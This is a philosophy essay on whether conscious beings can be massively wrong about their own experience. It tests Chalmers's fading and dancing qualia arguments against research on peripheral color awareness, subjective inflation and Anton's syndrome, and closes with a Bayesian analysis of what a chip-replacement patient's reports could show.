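In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested how much peripheral color people notice. They had 160 people each explore five 20-second videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Participants had no task except to look around as they normally would. The fifth video had normal color for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the software gradually removed the color from everything outside a circle around the person's gaze, and that area stayed gray for the last eight seconds. The circle moved with the eyes, so people saw color wherever they looked.

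When color remained only within a circle 10 degrees in radius, less than 5 percent of the visual field, 30 percent of people didn't notice the change. The figure rose to 50 percent at 17.5 degrees, 65 percent at 25 degrees and 83 percent at 32.5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues counted people as unaware only if they answered no to four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had noticed anything different about the colors. They then put everyone back into the scene and switched the peripheral color off and on. Everyone could see the difference, and those who had missed it earlier were astonished. Their eyes could detect the color, so the misses probably had more to do with attention than with the limits of their eyes.

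In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 20 people from the first to watch for the loss of color and press a button when they saw it. They enlarged the colored circle after each success and shrank it after each miss. Its radius settled at about 37.5 degrees on average, where people noticed the loss about half the time. Most of those who were only looking around had missed a loss of color beyond 32.5 degrees. Attention seems to have made a large difference, though these 20 people also had practice.

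Cohen and colleagues add that a circle of 37.5 degrees covers less than a third of the everyday visual field, so even people looking for a loss of color can miss it across most of what they see. However, the headset's picture extended only about 45 degrees to either side, so the experiment did not test the far edges of natural vision.

"We think we're aware of more than we are," Cohen told Science News Explores, in *You don't see as much color as you think*. His experiment asked people afterward whether they had noticed a change, but it didn't ask them, while the scene was gray, whether its edges looked colorful. So it didn't measure what they thought they were aware of. Their misses count as over-reports only if we add the common belief that the whole scene looks colorful, and Abid mentions an objection that many people hold no such belief until someone asks them a leading question. If I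 never had a view about the color at the edge of my vision, I haven't been wrong about it.

As with the gorilla, people may have experienced the gray and forgotten it, though Cohen and colleagues think it would be surprising to immediately forget such a large and lasting change.

### Inflated visibility

Other experiments ask people for a judgment on every trial, so they don't depend on a general belief about how scenes look. Hakwan Lau, Brian Odegaard and others have studied an effect they call subjective inflation. Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, define it as a difference in how people rate what they see between two conditions in which they perform equally well.

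Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, describe the basic experiment, which Rahnev and colleagues published in 2011. Observers tried to detect gratings (striped patterns) at attended and unattended locations. The experimenters gave the unattended gratings more contrast so that sensitivity, $d'$, was the same for both. Observers still said "yes, I see it" more often at the unattended locations, both when a grating was there and when it wasn't. When judging which way a grating tilted, they rated the unattended ones as more visible, though they judged the tilt no more accurately.

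Rahnev and colleagues explain this with the signal detection model that also applies to blindsight. They suppose that internal responses vary more at places a person isn't attending to. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these responses, equal to 1 at attended places and larger at unattended ones. Matching the sensitivity means that an unattended grating must shift the response by $\sigma d'$. If the observer uses the same criterion $k$ everywhere, then

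$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{stimulus}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sigma} - d'\right), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{blank}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right).$$

When $k$ is positive, extra noise works like a lower criterion. The table uses invented values, with $d' = 1$ and $k = 1.5$.

| Place | $\sigma$ | Says "yes" to gratings | Says "yes" to blanks | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
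| Attended | 1 | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| Unattended | 1.5 | 50% | 16% | 76% |

G.Y.'s caution led him to say "no" to things he could detect. Here noise leads people to say "yes" to things that aren't there.

*A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery* (Solovey, Graney and Lau, 2014) extended the result from unattended places to the periphery. Observers were more willing to report a faint stimulus at the edge of vision than at the center, even when they got feedback on their accuracy after each trial. Other researchers found a similar bias when people in a driving simulator had to detect the colors of pedestrians' clothing.

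Later work has supported only part of this account. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, showed 15 people two tilted gratings in turn, one at the center of gaze and one 30 degrees to the right, and asked which of their two judgments was more likely to be correct. When people were equally accurate in both places, they were more confident in the central judgment, the opposite of what we would expect from inflation. Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), a set of conference abstracts, includes a test by Odegaard's group. Observers again reported too many stimuli in the unattended periphery, even after being warned about the bias, but when performance was matched, their confidence fell with distance from the center.

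Li and Landy (2025), in *Visual confidence accurately tracks increased internal noise in peripheral vision*, found neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Observers located a brief blob and then marked a range that they thought contained it. A narrower range earned more points, but they earned nothing if the blob lay outside it. People located the blob less accurately the farther it was from the center of vision, and they widened the range about as much as an ideal observer would.

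Overconfidence does appear in some tasks. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, describe an experiment in which people classified scenes as desert, beach, mountain or forest, seeing only the middle of each picture or only its surroundings. At matched accuracy they trusted their peripheral judgments more. Beatson and colleagues suggest that confidence follows what peripheral vision is good at, which includes recognizing a kind of scene but not judging a small tilt. They conclude that inflation can't fully explain why the periphery seems rich. (Toscani also led the underconfidence study.)

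These results make it harder to argue that people are unaware of the limits of their peripheral vision. But they don't show that people describe their peripheral experience correctly, because someone can be modest about how well they judge a tilt and still insist that everything looks colorful.

Even where inflation is well established, it may not involve a mistake about experience. Abid points out that an observer who says "yes" to a blank might experience a faint illusory grating, in which case she is wrong about the screen but right about her experience. Or she might only believe that a grating is there, in which case she claims an experience she doesn't have. He thinks we should remain agnostic, since people can be confident that something is there without seeing it, as when you're sure there's a table in front of you with your eyes shut.

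One reason Knotts and colleagues think inflation changes how things look is that it survives feedback. They compare it to the illusion in which two equal lines with differently angled tails still look unequal after you have measured them. Abid replies that superstitions survive feedback too. Knotts and colleagues doubt that anything like a superstition affects judgments about gratings. They are probably right, but a mistaken habit of judgment can survive feedback without resembling a superstition.

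They do offer a helpful comparison for what inflated experience might be like. When a disk covers the corner of a square, you sense that the whole square is there, although you don't see the hidden corner. We may sense peripheral color in a similar way. In that case, the spectator at the game is right if she means only that the arena seems colorful, but wrong if she means that she sees vivid red at the edge of her vision.

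### Whether peripheral experience is rich

Daniel Dennett thinks that we seem to see a richly detailed world because we confuse information that is available with information that we already have. According to Beatson and colleagues, he holds that we can find out what is at the edge of a scene by moving our eyes or attention, so we assume that it was in our experience all along. On this view, experience is sparse and people over-report it. An identity theorist can cite these people as a precedent for Joe, since they are sane and alert but report color that they don't experience.

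Block thinks experience is rich and we can report only a small part of it. He relies partly on George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which people glimpsed twelve letters and felt that they had seen them all, but could name only about four. If a signal just after the letters disappeared told them which four to report, they could name those, whichever they were. Block concludes that they experienced all twelve. If he is right, the spectator's claim to see a colorful arena is true, so it is not a precedent for Joe's mistake.

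The virtual-reality result would then be another case of change blindness, in which people's peripheral experience turned gray and they failed to notice. Even if they would have wrongly said during those eight seconds that they still experienced color there, this was a brief lapse about something they weren't attending to, so it gives an identity theorist nothing beyond what the change-blindness experiments already provide.

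Their peripheral experience may have stayed in color if the brain supplied the missing color. According to the magazine Discover, Cohen and Rubenstein suggest that the brain combines glimpses from different moments into an experience of color across the whole scene. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues are investigating whether memory of a scene plays a part in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (2026).

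The best evidence that the brain can do something like this comes from the uniformity illusion. If you stare at the center of a display whose middle and surroundings differ, the surroundings often seem to change until they match the middle. In a 2026 study that Beatson and colleagues describe, the experimenters waited for this to happen and then changed the middle to match the original surroundings, making the display uniform. Many people went on seeing the surroundings as they had appeared in the illusion, and this affected the colors and sizes they reported. People in this state are right about their experience even though they are wrong about the display.

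Two other papers argue that people's poor performance in the periphery is weak evidence that experience there is sparse. Rosenholtz (2020) suggests in *Demystifying visual awareness* that peripheral vision keeps much useful information but loses just what many laboratory tasks require. *What is visible across the visual field?* argues that lower sensitivity away from the center doesn't mean the periphery can't represent color or sharpness as the center does.

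People also notice some of what they are missing. In the honeycomb illusion, each cell of a regular pattern contains small barbs. People see the barbs only near the point they are looking at, and they realize that the pattern looks different farther out. So we don't always assume that the periphery has as much detail as the center.

Lau and Brown offer another reason to think the spectator is right. They defend higher-order theories, on which a visual state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in that state. On the strongest version, this representation alone determines what her experience is like. If she represents herself as vividly seeing color at the edge of her vision, then she has a vivid experience of color, even if the signals from the edge of her eye are weak. Her judgment, or the representation behind it, makes her experience rich, rather than reporting a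 richness already in her visual system. Lau and Brown find it "outlandish" to say that people in cases like this merely think they have the experiences they report. Chalmers says something similar about Joe.

Lau and Brown also consider a compromise in which the inner representation determines how vivid an experience is and the visual signals determine its specific content. Someone with weak signals might then experience color without experiencing any particular color, and they suspect that ordinary peripheral vision is often like this. The spectator would be right to say that the edge of the scene looks colorful, but might be wrong to say that it looks red.

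A higher-order theorist could agree with Chalmers about Joe. If Joe's experience depends on how he represents his own seeing, and a functional isomorph represents it as Dave does, then the uniforms look as bright to Joe as they do to Dave. An identity theorist could hold that only neural tissue can form the right kind of representation, in which case Joe's experience might fade. But healthy people have that tissue, so on this theory the spectator still has the rich experience she reports, and her case is not a precedent for Joe's fading.

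So peripheral vision gives the identity theorist a precedent only if peripheral experience is sparse and people claim otherwise. Block accepts Joe's error, but he can't say that healthy people already make the same mistake about the periphery, because he thinks that experience is rich and that they are mostly right about it. An identity theorist who doesn't share his view of experience can side with Dennett on this point. But *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that inflation wouldn't support her, because its defenders usually say that people experience an illusory grating, which is different content rather than an absence of content.

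### Schwitzgebel's argument from disagreement

In 2010 Schwitzgebel argued that disagreement about how much we experience at once should make Joe's error easier to accept. Some people say their experience at any moment is full of visual detail, sounds, bodily sensations and much else. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time, so that while they are reading they have no experience of their feet in their shoes. Schwitzgebel doesn't think the two groups are using words differently or having radically different experiences, so he concludes that at least one group must be badly wrong about its own experience. If ordinary people can make mistakes like that, he says, it isn't absurd to suppose that Joe could.

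He also explains how the mistake could arise. A child who wonders whether the refrigerator light is always on will find it on every time she opens the door. Likewise, checking whether you are experiencing your feet may produce the experience, and you may wrongly conclude that it was there all along. This would make people report more experience than they have, as Joe does.

Either of the argument's assumptions could be false. People who call experience rich may mean phenomenal experience, while those who call it sparse may mean what they can access, in which case both could be right. People may also differ in how rich their experience is. Schwitzgebel has argued against both possibilities, and his conclusion depends on those arguments.

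If the assumptions hold, the disagreement is a bigger problem for Chalmers than the errors of distracted pedestrians, because many of the people who disagree are philosophers and psychologists who have thought hard about the question and have all the concepts they need. The problem remains whichever side is wrong. If experience is rich, those who call it sparse are claiming too little, which is the opposite of Joe's mistake, so they aren't a precedent for over-reporting. But they are still rational people who are badly wrong about their experience, and that is evidence against the accuracy premise.

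Chalmers could reply that his premise concerns people's judgments about what they are attending to. Both sides would agree about how a red uniform looks when they are staring at it. They disagree mostly about the rest of experience, and nobody can settle that by attending more carefully, because attention may change the experience they are trying to observe. I think this is a good reply, but it requires Chalmers to limit his premise to the small part of experience that a person is attending to at any moment, whereas he wanted to say that conscious beings are generally right about their experience.

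If peripheral experience is sparse, the identity theorist can also explain how Joe could be wrong about his experience. In Dennett's account, people judge their experience to be rich because information is available when they look for it. Joe's chips leave all that information available, so he would judge his experience to be rich whether it was or not. We can't tell from ordinary central vision whether people's judgments follow their experience or the available information, because the two match there. In a sparse periphery the two would differ, and people's judgments would follow the information.

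Dennett wouldn't accept this use of his account, because he sees no further fact about Joe's experience for Joe to be wrong about. The explanation also depends on peripheral experience being sparse, which the experiments haven't shown. Even if it is sparse, the mistake would concern only what a person isn't looking at. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* reports that 99 percent of the visual field lies outside the central region that contains no rods. But when the spectator turns to look at the far side of the arena, she sees the color she claimed to see there, whereas Joe still sees pale pink when he looks directly at a red uniform.

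## Anton's syndrome: blindness that is denied

Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind because of brain damage, but they insist that they can see, and they describe things that aren't there. In about 63 AD, the Roman writer Seneca described a case in his wife's maid, who was blind but kept denying it, as Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri (2022) recount in *Case Report*. The syndrome is named after the neurologist Gabriel Anton, who wrote about such patients in the 1890s.

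The blindness usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, most often from a stroke. The eyes may be healthy, so the pupils can still respond to light, as *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* explains. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, count fewer than 30 published cases of the syndrome since 1965. They add that most people blinded by cortical damage don't deny it, so something more than lost sight must be involved.

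### Two patients

*Facial blindsight* (Solcà, Guggisberg and colleagues, 2015) describes A.M., who had a stroke during heart surgery at 67. The stroke damaged the cortex in his right parietal and occipital lobes and his left temporal and occipital lobes. He couldn't detect a hand or a light anywhere in his visual field, but he denied that anything was wrong with his sight. When the doctors asked what he saw, he described an imaginary scene that drew on his other senses. For instance, he heard someone in the room and described a person in red clothes and a green hat.

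Two months later he could detect only a strong flashlight pointed straight into his eyes, and only on his left. When the examiners waved a hand in front of his face, he noticed no change in the scene he claimed to see. But he seemed to keep eye contact with people and to recognize some of his therapists by sight, so Solcà and colleagues gave him forced-choice tests with 60 to 72 trials each.

| What A.M. had to choose between | Correct | Chance |
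|---|---|---|
| Circle, square, triangle or cross | 17% | 25% |
| Drawings of animals and objects | 58% | 50% |
| Frightening and harmless pictures without human faces | 53% | 50% |
| Real and jumbled faces | 82% | 50% |
| Fearful and neutral faces | 91% | 50% |
| His own therapists and those of other departments | 93% | 50% |
| Actors, politicians, sportsmen and unknown people | 75% | 25% |

He did well only with faces, and he couldn't name or describe any of them. Shown a photograph of his wife, he said it was his best friend, a man who visited him every day. Solcà and colleagues conclude that he processed faces unconsciously, as patients with blindsight are usually said to do. Phillips, who thinks blindsight is very poor conscious vision, might suspect that A.M. had some faint experience of faces. That would make A.M. even more like Joe, because he would be claiming ordinary sight based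 on a little visual experience.

JC, a 39-year-old man described by Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues, had a burst aneurysm. Bleeding and later strokes damaged both occipital lobes and large parts of his right frontal and parietal lobes. He also had severe bleeding inside both eyes. He could no longer sense light, yet he acted as if he could see. At home he tripped over the furniture and told his wife, "you have a mess here." He repeatedly asked for the keys to his yellow truck, because it was badly parked and he wanted to drive it to buy beer, and he became aggressive when his family challenged him.

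These patients do not seem to be bluffing, since a man who is only pretending to see has no reason to walk into the furniture. Patients who deny that an arm is paralyzed also act on what they say. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues mention an experiment in which such patients chose to tie their shoelaces with both hands when they could have chosen a one-handed task. If the causal role of a state determines what a person judges, JC judges that he can see.

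### What the patients experience

Anton's syndrome is the most direct human precedent for Joe's error. The patients are conscious, since they hear, feel and hold conversations. They claim visual experience that they probably lack, so they err in the same direction as Joe, whereas G.Y. and the people who missed the gorilla claimed too little, if they were wrong at all. The patients' error also covers a whole sense, not just the edge of the visual field, and is larger than that of the Joe at the basketball game, who still sees pink.

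Still, the patients may have some visual experience that doesn't come from their eyes. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995), in *Imagery without perception*, studied a woman who was completely blind after strokes in both hemispheres but denied it. A scan showed that almost all of her primary visual cortex was gone. The researchers could often trace the things she claimed to see to something she had just heard or touched, which seemed to have called up a mental image. She could apparently still form such images, because she correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colors of objects. Goldenberg and colleagues suggest she may have mistaken her images for sight. A.M.'s visitor in the green hat could have the same explanation.

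If so, her error was partly about the source of her experience. Someone who mistakes a recorded concert for a live broadcast is wrong about where the music comes from, but she still hears music. The woman may likewise have been right that she was experiencing color and shape, but wrong that her eyes were producing the experience.

How much this helps Chalmers depends on how vivid her mental images were, which nobody knows. Most people's mental images are much fainter than what they see. If hers were equally faint and she took them for ordinary sight, she judged a faint experience to be vivid, as Joe does. If they were as vivid as sight, she was right about their vividness, and her case is no precedent for Joe's.

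Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri suggest a different source. Their patient could detect fast movement, probably because MT+, the motion area, had survived on one side. They speculate that signals from this area give him the impression of seeing, with no input from the primary visual cortex to correct it, and that he makes up the details when asked what he sees. On this account, too, the patient might have a little visual experience while claiming much more.

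Some theorists would say that the patients are right about their experience. On the strongest higher-order theories, representing oneself as seeing a green hat is enough to have the experience of seeing one. Most readers will probably find that harder to believe about a blind person than about a healthy person's peripheral vision.

In the videos of paralyzed patients that Block has watched, doctors ask whether the patients are moving an arm, but never whether they are having the *experience* of moving it. The case reports on Anton's syndrome similarly record what patients say they can see. Someone who says "I can see" is claiming an ability, and we need a further step to conclude that she is also judging her experience. That step is small in A.M.'s case, because he described colors.

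### Chalmers's reply and two answers to it

Chalmers accepts that people who deny their blindness believe they are having visual experiences when they probably aren't. He replies that they aren't fully rational, that their mechanisms for forming beliefs are impaired, and that in such a system "anything goes." Joe, by contrast, has no psychiatric disorder that biases his reasoning and doesn't make up stories to cover his errors. The patients therefore don't count against the claim that a rational being with unimpaired mechanisms can't be massively mistaken about its experience.

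JC's case fits this description well. During the weeks when he denied being blind, he also said that he was already dead, that gunshots had scarred his face, and that there was a corpse in his bed. The belief that one is dead, which neurologists call Cotard syndrome, is at least as strange as the belief that one is Napoleon.

Block responds with the case of patients who deny that they are paralyzed. When asked to raise a paralyzed arm, such a patient says that it moved, although it stayed still. Block cites a study by Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that these patients are probably not hallucinating the movement. They may experience the arm as still while claiming that it is moving. He also cites evidence that patients who deny one disability may complain about others, which would be surprising if their judgment had failed in general.

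Block concedes that these patients are irrational, because they try to walk on a paralyzed leg and fall. But he thinks their error comes from a failure in the connection between experience and thinking, and that connection could also fail in someone who reasons perfectly well.

The patients don't establish this part of Block's answer, which is an argument about how the mind is organized. They show that a conscious person can be badly wrong about her present condition, but not that this can happen while she is reasoning well, since Block agrees that the patients are irrational.

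Suppose the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. Someone who identifies experience with brain activity might expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache as Dave does, but to have no visual experience and not notice. Mogensen hopes to show that an identity theorist needn't accept this result. He also points out that patients with Anton's syndrome are already something like this blind Joe, so he asks Chalmers to explain why it is much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than that these patients are.

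Chalmers can say that Joe is rational and the patients are not. That is a good answer only if the patients' irrationality causes their error. If it only accompanies the error, rational patients might make the same error.

### Whether anything else is wrong with the patients

Chalmers first needs evidence, other than the denial, that the patients' mechanisms are impaired. If the denial were enough, Joe's false beliefs would by the same standard show that his mechanisms are impaired too. The claim about unimpaired minds would then not apply to Joe. Block makes a similar argument about functional disorder.

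Independent evidence exists for some patients. JC's alertness, attention, memory and speech were normal at his first examination, but his judgment was severely impaired and he had delusions. Two months after the hemorrhage, he was confused about time and place, had poor memory, planned badly, and often failed to recognize his own errors. This second assessment relied on conversation and bedside examination because he was too agitated and uncooperative for formal tests.

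Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri describe a 57-year-old man who went blind when his brain became inflamed, decades after radiation treatment for a tumor. While he was denying his blindness, his speech wandered from topic to topic and included invented words. He also had severe memory problems and reduced alertness.

We know less about the others. Solcà and colleagues report no tests of A.M.'s memory or reasoning, though he could follow the instructions for seven tasks. The woman who seemed to mistake her mental images for sight could answer questions about letters and objects, so she had kept some knowledge, but we can learn little from this about how she reasoned.

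Chalmers is right that some of these patients have other impairments, and two of the best-described patients had serious ones. But we would expect this whether or not the impairments cause the denial, because strokes and inflammation large enough to blind someone often damage other parts of the brain too.

JC's treatment provides some evidence that people can deny their blindness without their reasoning being impaired more generally. After his doctors gave him an antipsychotic and a mood stabilizer, his other symptoms responded well, but he went on denying his blindness and making up things he claimed to have seen. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues attribute both the denial and his belief that he was dead to a failure to monitor his own mind, caused by damage to his right frontal and parietal lobes. If they are right, it is a little surprising that the drugs relieved the belief but not the denial.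 But his other symptoms may not have fully resolved, and the report doesn't describe another test of his reasoning.

The 57-year-old man also kept up his denial, even after treatment had restored the sight he had before the attack. He was glad to have recovered, but he insisted that he had never been blind and blamed his trouble on badly fitted glasses. Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri think disordered thought might explain the descriptions he invented but can't fully explain such a persistent denial. However, by then he was making a claim about the past, and his memory had been very poor during the weeks he was blind, so he may have been wrong because he couldn't remember them.

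Researchers have no agreed explanation for the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* lists memory loss or confusion as one possibility, which would fit Chalmers's view. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* says that the cause is unknown but is probably more often damage to the fibers beneath the parietal cortex, which cuts some brain areas off from others. *Anton's Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection* (Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues, 2007) favors a disconnection for a patient whose damage was confined to the left occipital lobe and the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the hemispheres. If disconnection is the usual cause, patients might reason soundly but lack the information that they are blind. This is close to the separation that Block describes, but a disconnection would still be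 a break in the brain's organization, which Joe does not have.

The reasoning that Chalmers calls impaired may also matter more to how long the error lasts than to how it begins. A newly blind person who reasons well has plenty of ways to find out that she is blind. She bumps into tables, she can't find the door, and her family and doctors tell her. To go on believing that she can see, she has to explain all this away, as JC did when he blamed his wife's housekeeping. That is poor reasoning, and it is evidence of irrationality over and above the original false belief. (A single fall on a paralyzed leg is weaker evidence, because anyone who believed that the leg worked would fall.)

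Joe can keep his false belief without reasoning badly, because he encounters nothing that contradicts it. An identity theorist can therefore say that the patients' irrationality protects their belief from evidence Joe never encounters. This reply doesn't explain why the patients believe they can see in the first place.

Chalmers can point out that most people who go blind from cortical damage know they have lost their visual experience. He relies on this regularity, and the rarity of Anton's syndrome suggests that exceptions require further damage.

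But an identity theorist expects the same pattern. On Schwitzgebel's model, introspection works from the signals that other parts of the brain send it. Damage to the visual cortex destroys the experience and also stops or changes the signals, so a patient with healthy introspection will usually notice. In Joe, the chips keep sending the usual signals. Ordinary cases of blindness therefore can't show whether people notice the loss of the experience or the loss of the signals.

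### What gives the patients away

The patients' behavior shows that they are wrong. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who told her doctors about her surroundings but walked into objects. A.M. couldn't tell a circle from a cross. Joe, by contrast, can sort paint samples as finely as Dave, and he is right when he says that the uniforms are bright red.

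The patients are therefore wrong about the world as well as about their experience, and we discover their errors about experience through their errors about the world. We think A.M. had no experience of a green hat partly because he would have described one whether or not the visitor was wearing it. If he had described every visitor's clothes correctly and passed every test of vision, his doctors would have concluded that he could see, and nobody would have cited him as someone wrong about his experience.

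Like blindsight, Anton's syndrome is compatible with Chalmers's principle about functional isomorphs, because these patients are not isomorphs of sighted people. The syndrome casts doubt only on the broad form of the accuracy premise, that conscious beings generally judge their experience correctly.

The patients may also know more about their blindness than they say. In his 1996 paper, Block notes that doctors can often elicit implicit knowledge of the blindness from people who deny it. Joe has no such knowledge if Chalmers is right, against Searle, that Joe's mind has no room for it.

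## A switch between neurons and chips: what acceptance costs

Patients who deny their blindness walk into things, but Joe never does anything that reveals his error. Anyone who accepts that Joe could exist also has to consider a stranger case, which Chalmers calls dancing qualia. In this case, a person's experience changes dramatically from one second to the next, and he notices nothing even though he is paying full attention.

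### The backup circuit

Chalmers devised the case because the fading argument doesn't rule out that a silicon isomorph of Dave might be conscious but have different experiences, so that an apple looks blue to it and red to Dave. The subjects between them could see intermediate colors, and none would need to be as mistaken as Joe.

Chalmers again imagines a series that runs from Dave to the isomorph, and considers the subjects with 10 percent of their neurons replaced, 20 percent, and so on. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable steps couldn't lead from one to the other. So somewhere in the series, two subjects differ in at most a tenth of their brains but have experiences different enough that one person who had both would notice. For simplicity, suppose one of them is Dave and the other, whom Chalmers calls Bill, sees the apple as blue.

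A surgeon now copies Bill's silicon circuit and installs it in Dave's head as a backup for the neurons that do the same job. Both circuits receive the same signals, but only one at a time affects the rest of the brain, and a switch determines which. While the neurons are connected, Dave sees a red apple, and the idle chips don't affect his experience. Flipping the switch connects the chips instead and makes Dave physically like Bill, apart from some idle neurons, so the apple should look blue to him. Flipping it back and forth should make the apple's color alternate between red and blue in his experience.

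Yet Dave notices nothing. His brain keeps working exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch, so he doesn't jump, exclaim, or even lose his train of thought. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that a rational person could stare at an apple and miss such a change, so he concludes that Bill must see red after all.

An identity theorist might object that Dave's idle neurons still receive their usual signals, and so may still be in the state she identifies with seeing red. Chalmers allows for a version of the case in which the surgeon cuts off the idle circuit's inputs too, or destroys it after the switch. This precaution isn't needed to answer Block, because he doesn't think a disconnected piece of visual cortex sees anything.

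The switch can't test every difference between isomorphs. If it exchanged half the brain, it might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare with his own. Chalmers thinks the limit may be 20 or 25 percent of the brain. A circuit that ran much faster or slower than Dave's neurons wouldn't work in his head. The argument also doesn't rule out a very slight difference, such as that between two neighboring shades of dark red, since nobody would expect to notice it.

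### From fading to dancing

An identity theorist who thinks that chips support no experience has no reason to expect a blue apple. But Chalmers points out that the same switch could make the subject's experience go from vivid to tepid and back. On the invented scale where Dave's vividness is 1 and Robot's is 0, vividness must fall by 1 over the ten steps of the series, so it falls by at least 0.1 in at least one step. That is ten times the difference I supposed a person would need to tell two experiences apart. If color experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, the surgeon could remove far more of the vividness by replacing only that area.

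To accept Joe and reject the dance, she would have to find something the switch does that ordinary surgery doesn't. Schwitzgebel mentions in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that someone with a switch and two parallel circuits isn't an exact isomorph of someone without them, and that the extra parts might affect experience if it depends on the whole system. He sets this aside, and it wouldn't help her much anyway, because the surgeon could do without the switch by replacing the neurons with chips and then reversing the operation.

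The dance also makes the subject's error harder to explain away. If a concept of an experience contains a sample of it, some of Joe's judgments are true, because he may mean only that his colors are vivid by his own standards. That doesn't help Dave when he wrongly judges that the apple looks just as it did a second ago, because he is comparing two of his own experiences.

In 1995 Chalmers called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia. Mogensen, citing a note in Chalmers's 2010 book, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument, but Mogensen doesn't say why.

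The order matters little to anyone who accepts the introspection-signal account of Joe's error, because that account explains both cases in the same way. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, applies it to the switch and thinks it is not at all absurd to suppose that the introspection module would fail to detect the change. The speed of the switch makes no difference, because comparing the apple with a memory of it also relies on signals that haven't changed.

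In the 2024 post, Schwitzgebel also considers a view on which the state of the module itself determines what a person experiences. On this view, the surgeon would have to back up the module. Schwitzgebel says that when it switches to silicon, the subject has no concept or memory suited to catching the difference, much as you might blink and not notice that you are now seeing a slightly different maroon. This comparison is less convincing, as he partly concedes. Our concepts and memories of color are too coarse to catch small differences in maroon, but they easily separate red from blue.

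An unnoticed interruption would be easier to accept than an unnoticed change. Mogensen cites evidence that ordinary experience may come in separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we would expect nobody to notice the gaps, since we have no experience during them. Dave is conscious the whole time, so an identity theorist can't explain his failure to notice the change this way.

### Whether our own experience is changing now

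If experience can change without the subject noticing, yours might be changing as you read this. Chalmers calls this a worrying thought. The molecules in a brain constantly move and are replaced. Natural selection should keep neurons working reliably, but it can't preserve a feature that makes no difference to what they do. If experience depended on such features, our color experiences could be changing all the time. We ordinarily dismiss this idea because we assume we would notice, and someone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

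The identity theorist can reply that these molecular changes differ in kind from the switch to chips. A glass of water emptied and refilled from the tap contains different molecules but still contains water. Similarly, identity theory identifies an experience with a *type* of brain state, and a neuron that replaces a worn-out protein with another of the same sort can remain in a state of the same type. For Block, the conversion of signals from electrical to chemical form and back may be what matters. The surgeon's chips remove that mechanism, which ordinary turnover leaves in place.

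Identity theory answers part of Chalmers's challenge by giving a principled place to draw the line between changes that affect experience and changes that don't, at the boundary of the neural type. Chalmers says that only function provides such a place, and that there is no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should affect experience when a change within neurons doesn't.

It is hard to say where that boundary lies. Suppose that, as people age, some of their neurons began to use a slightly different protein that did exactly the same work. Their experience might change if the relevant type includes the exact protein, but not if it includes only electrochemical signaling. Nobody could find out by asking them, because their reports would be the same in either case. Block has a reason to prefer the broader type, because he thinks that mechanisms matter and particular materials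 don't. But if the type is broad enough, chips will qualify too, and the theory becomes a form of functionalism.

So she can explain why ordinary turnover needn't change our experience, but she can't show that it doesn't. The possibility of unnoticed change gives her no reason to think it is happening, though she can no longer rule it out by arguing that we would notice.

### What the reports can show

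We might hope to settle all this by performing the surgery and asking the patient. Bayes' rule shows why that wouldn't work. Let $I$ be identity theory, on which Joe's experience has faded, and let $O$ be organizational invariance, on which it is as vivid as Dave's. Let $R$ be Joe's report that the uniforms look bright red. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid R)}{P(O \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid I)}{P(R \mid O)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(O)}.$$

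The last fraction gives the odds between the theories before Joe speaks, and the fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, measures how much his report should change them. Joe's chips guarantee the same report on either theory, so $P(R \mid I)$ and $P(R \mid O)$ are both 1, and so is their ratio. His report should therefore leave the odds unchanged. Someone who thought organizational invariance three times as likely before hearing it should still think so afterward. Reports from a thousand such patients would make no difference either, since each would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

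Reports are good evidence when theories predict different reports. Suppose one theory identifies the experience of motion with activity in MT+, and another identifies it with activity somewhere else. A patient loses MT+ and says that nothing seems to move any more. If that report had a probability of 0.9 on the MT+ theory and 0.1 on its rival, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and even odds would become nine to one in favor of the MT+ theory.

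Chalmers says there is no point in performing the experiment, because "we know what the result will be." He would report a constant shade of red. But he adds that the surgery would make him even more convinced that function determines experience, and that the evidence, though not proof, would be hard to dispute seriously. If the result was certain on both theories, it should not change how convinced he is.

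An essay on the blog Vacchablogga uses Chalmers's remark to argue that no possible observation could favor the accuracy premise over a narrower principle that covers only beings who have always been made of the same sort of material as humans. Both principles cover everyone we have ever questioned, so the accuracy of ordinary people's reports has a likelihood ratio of 1, as Joe's report does.

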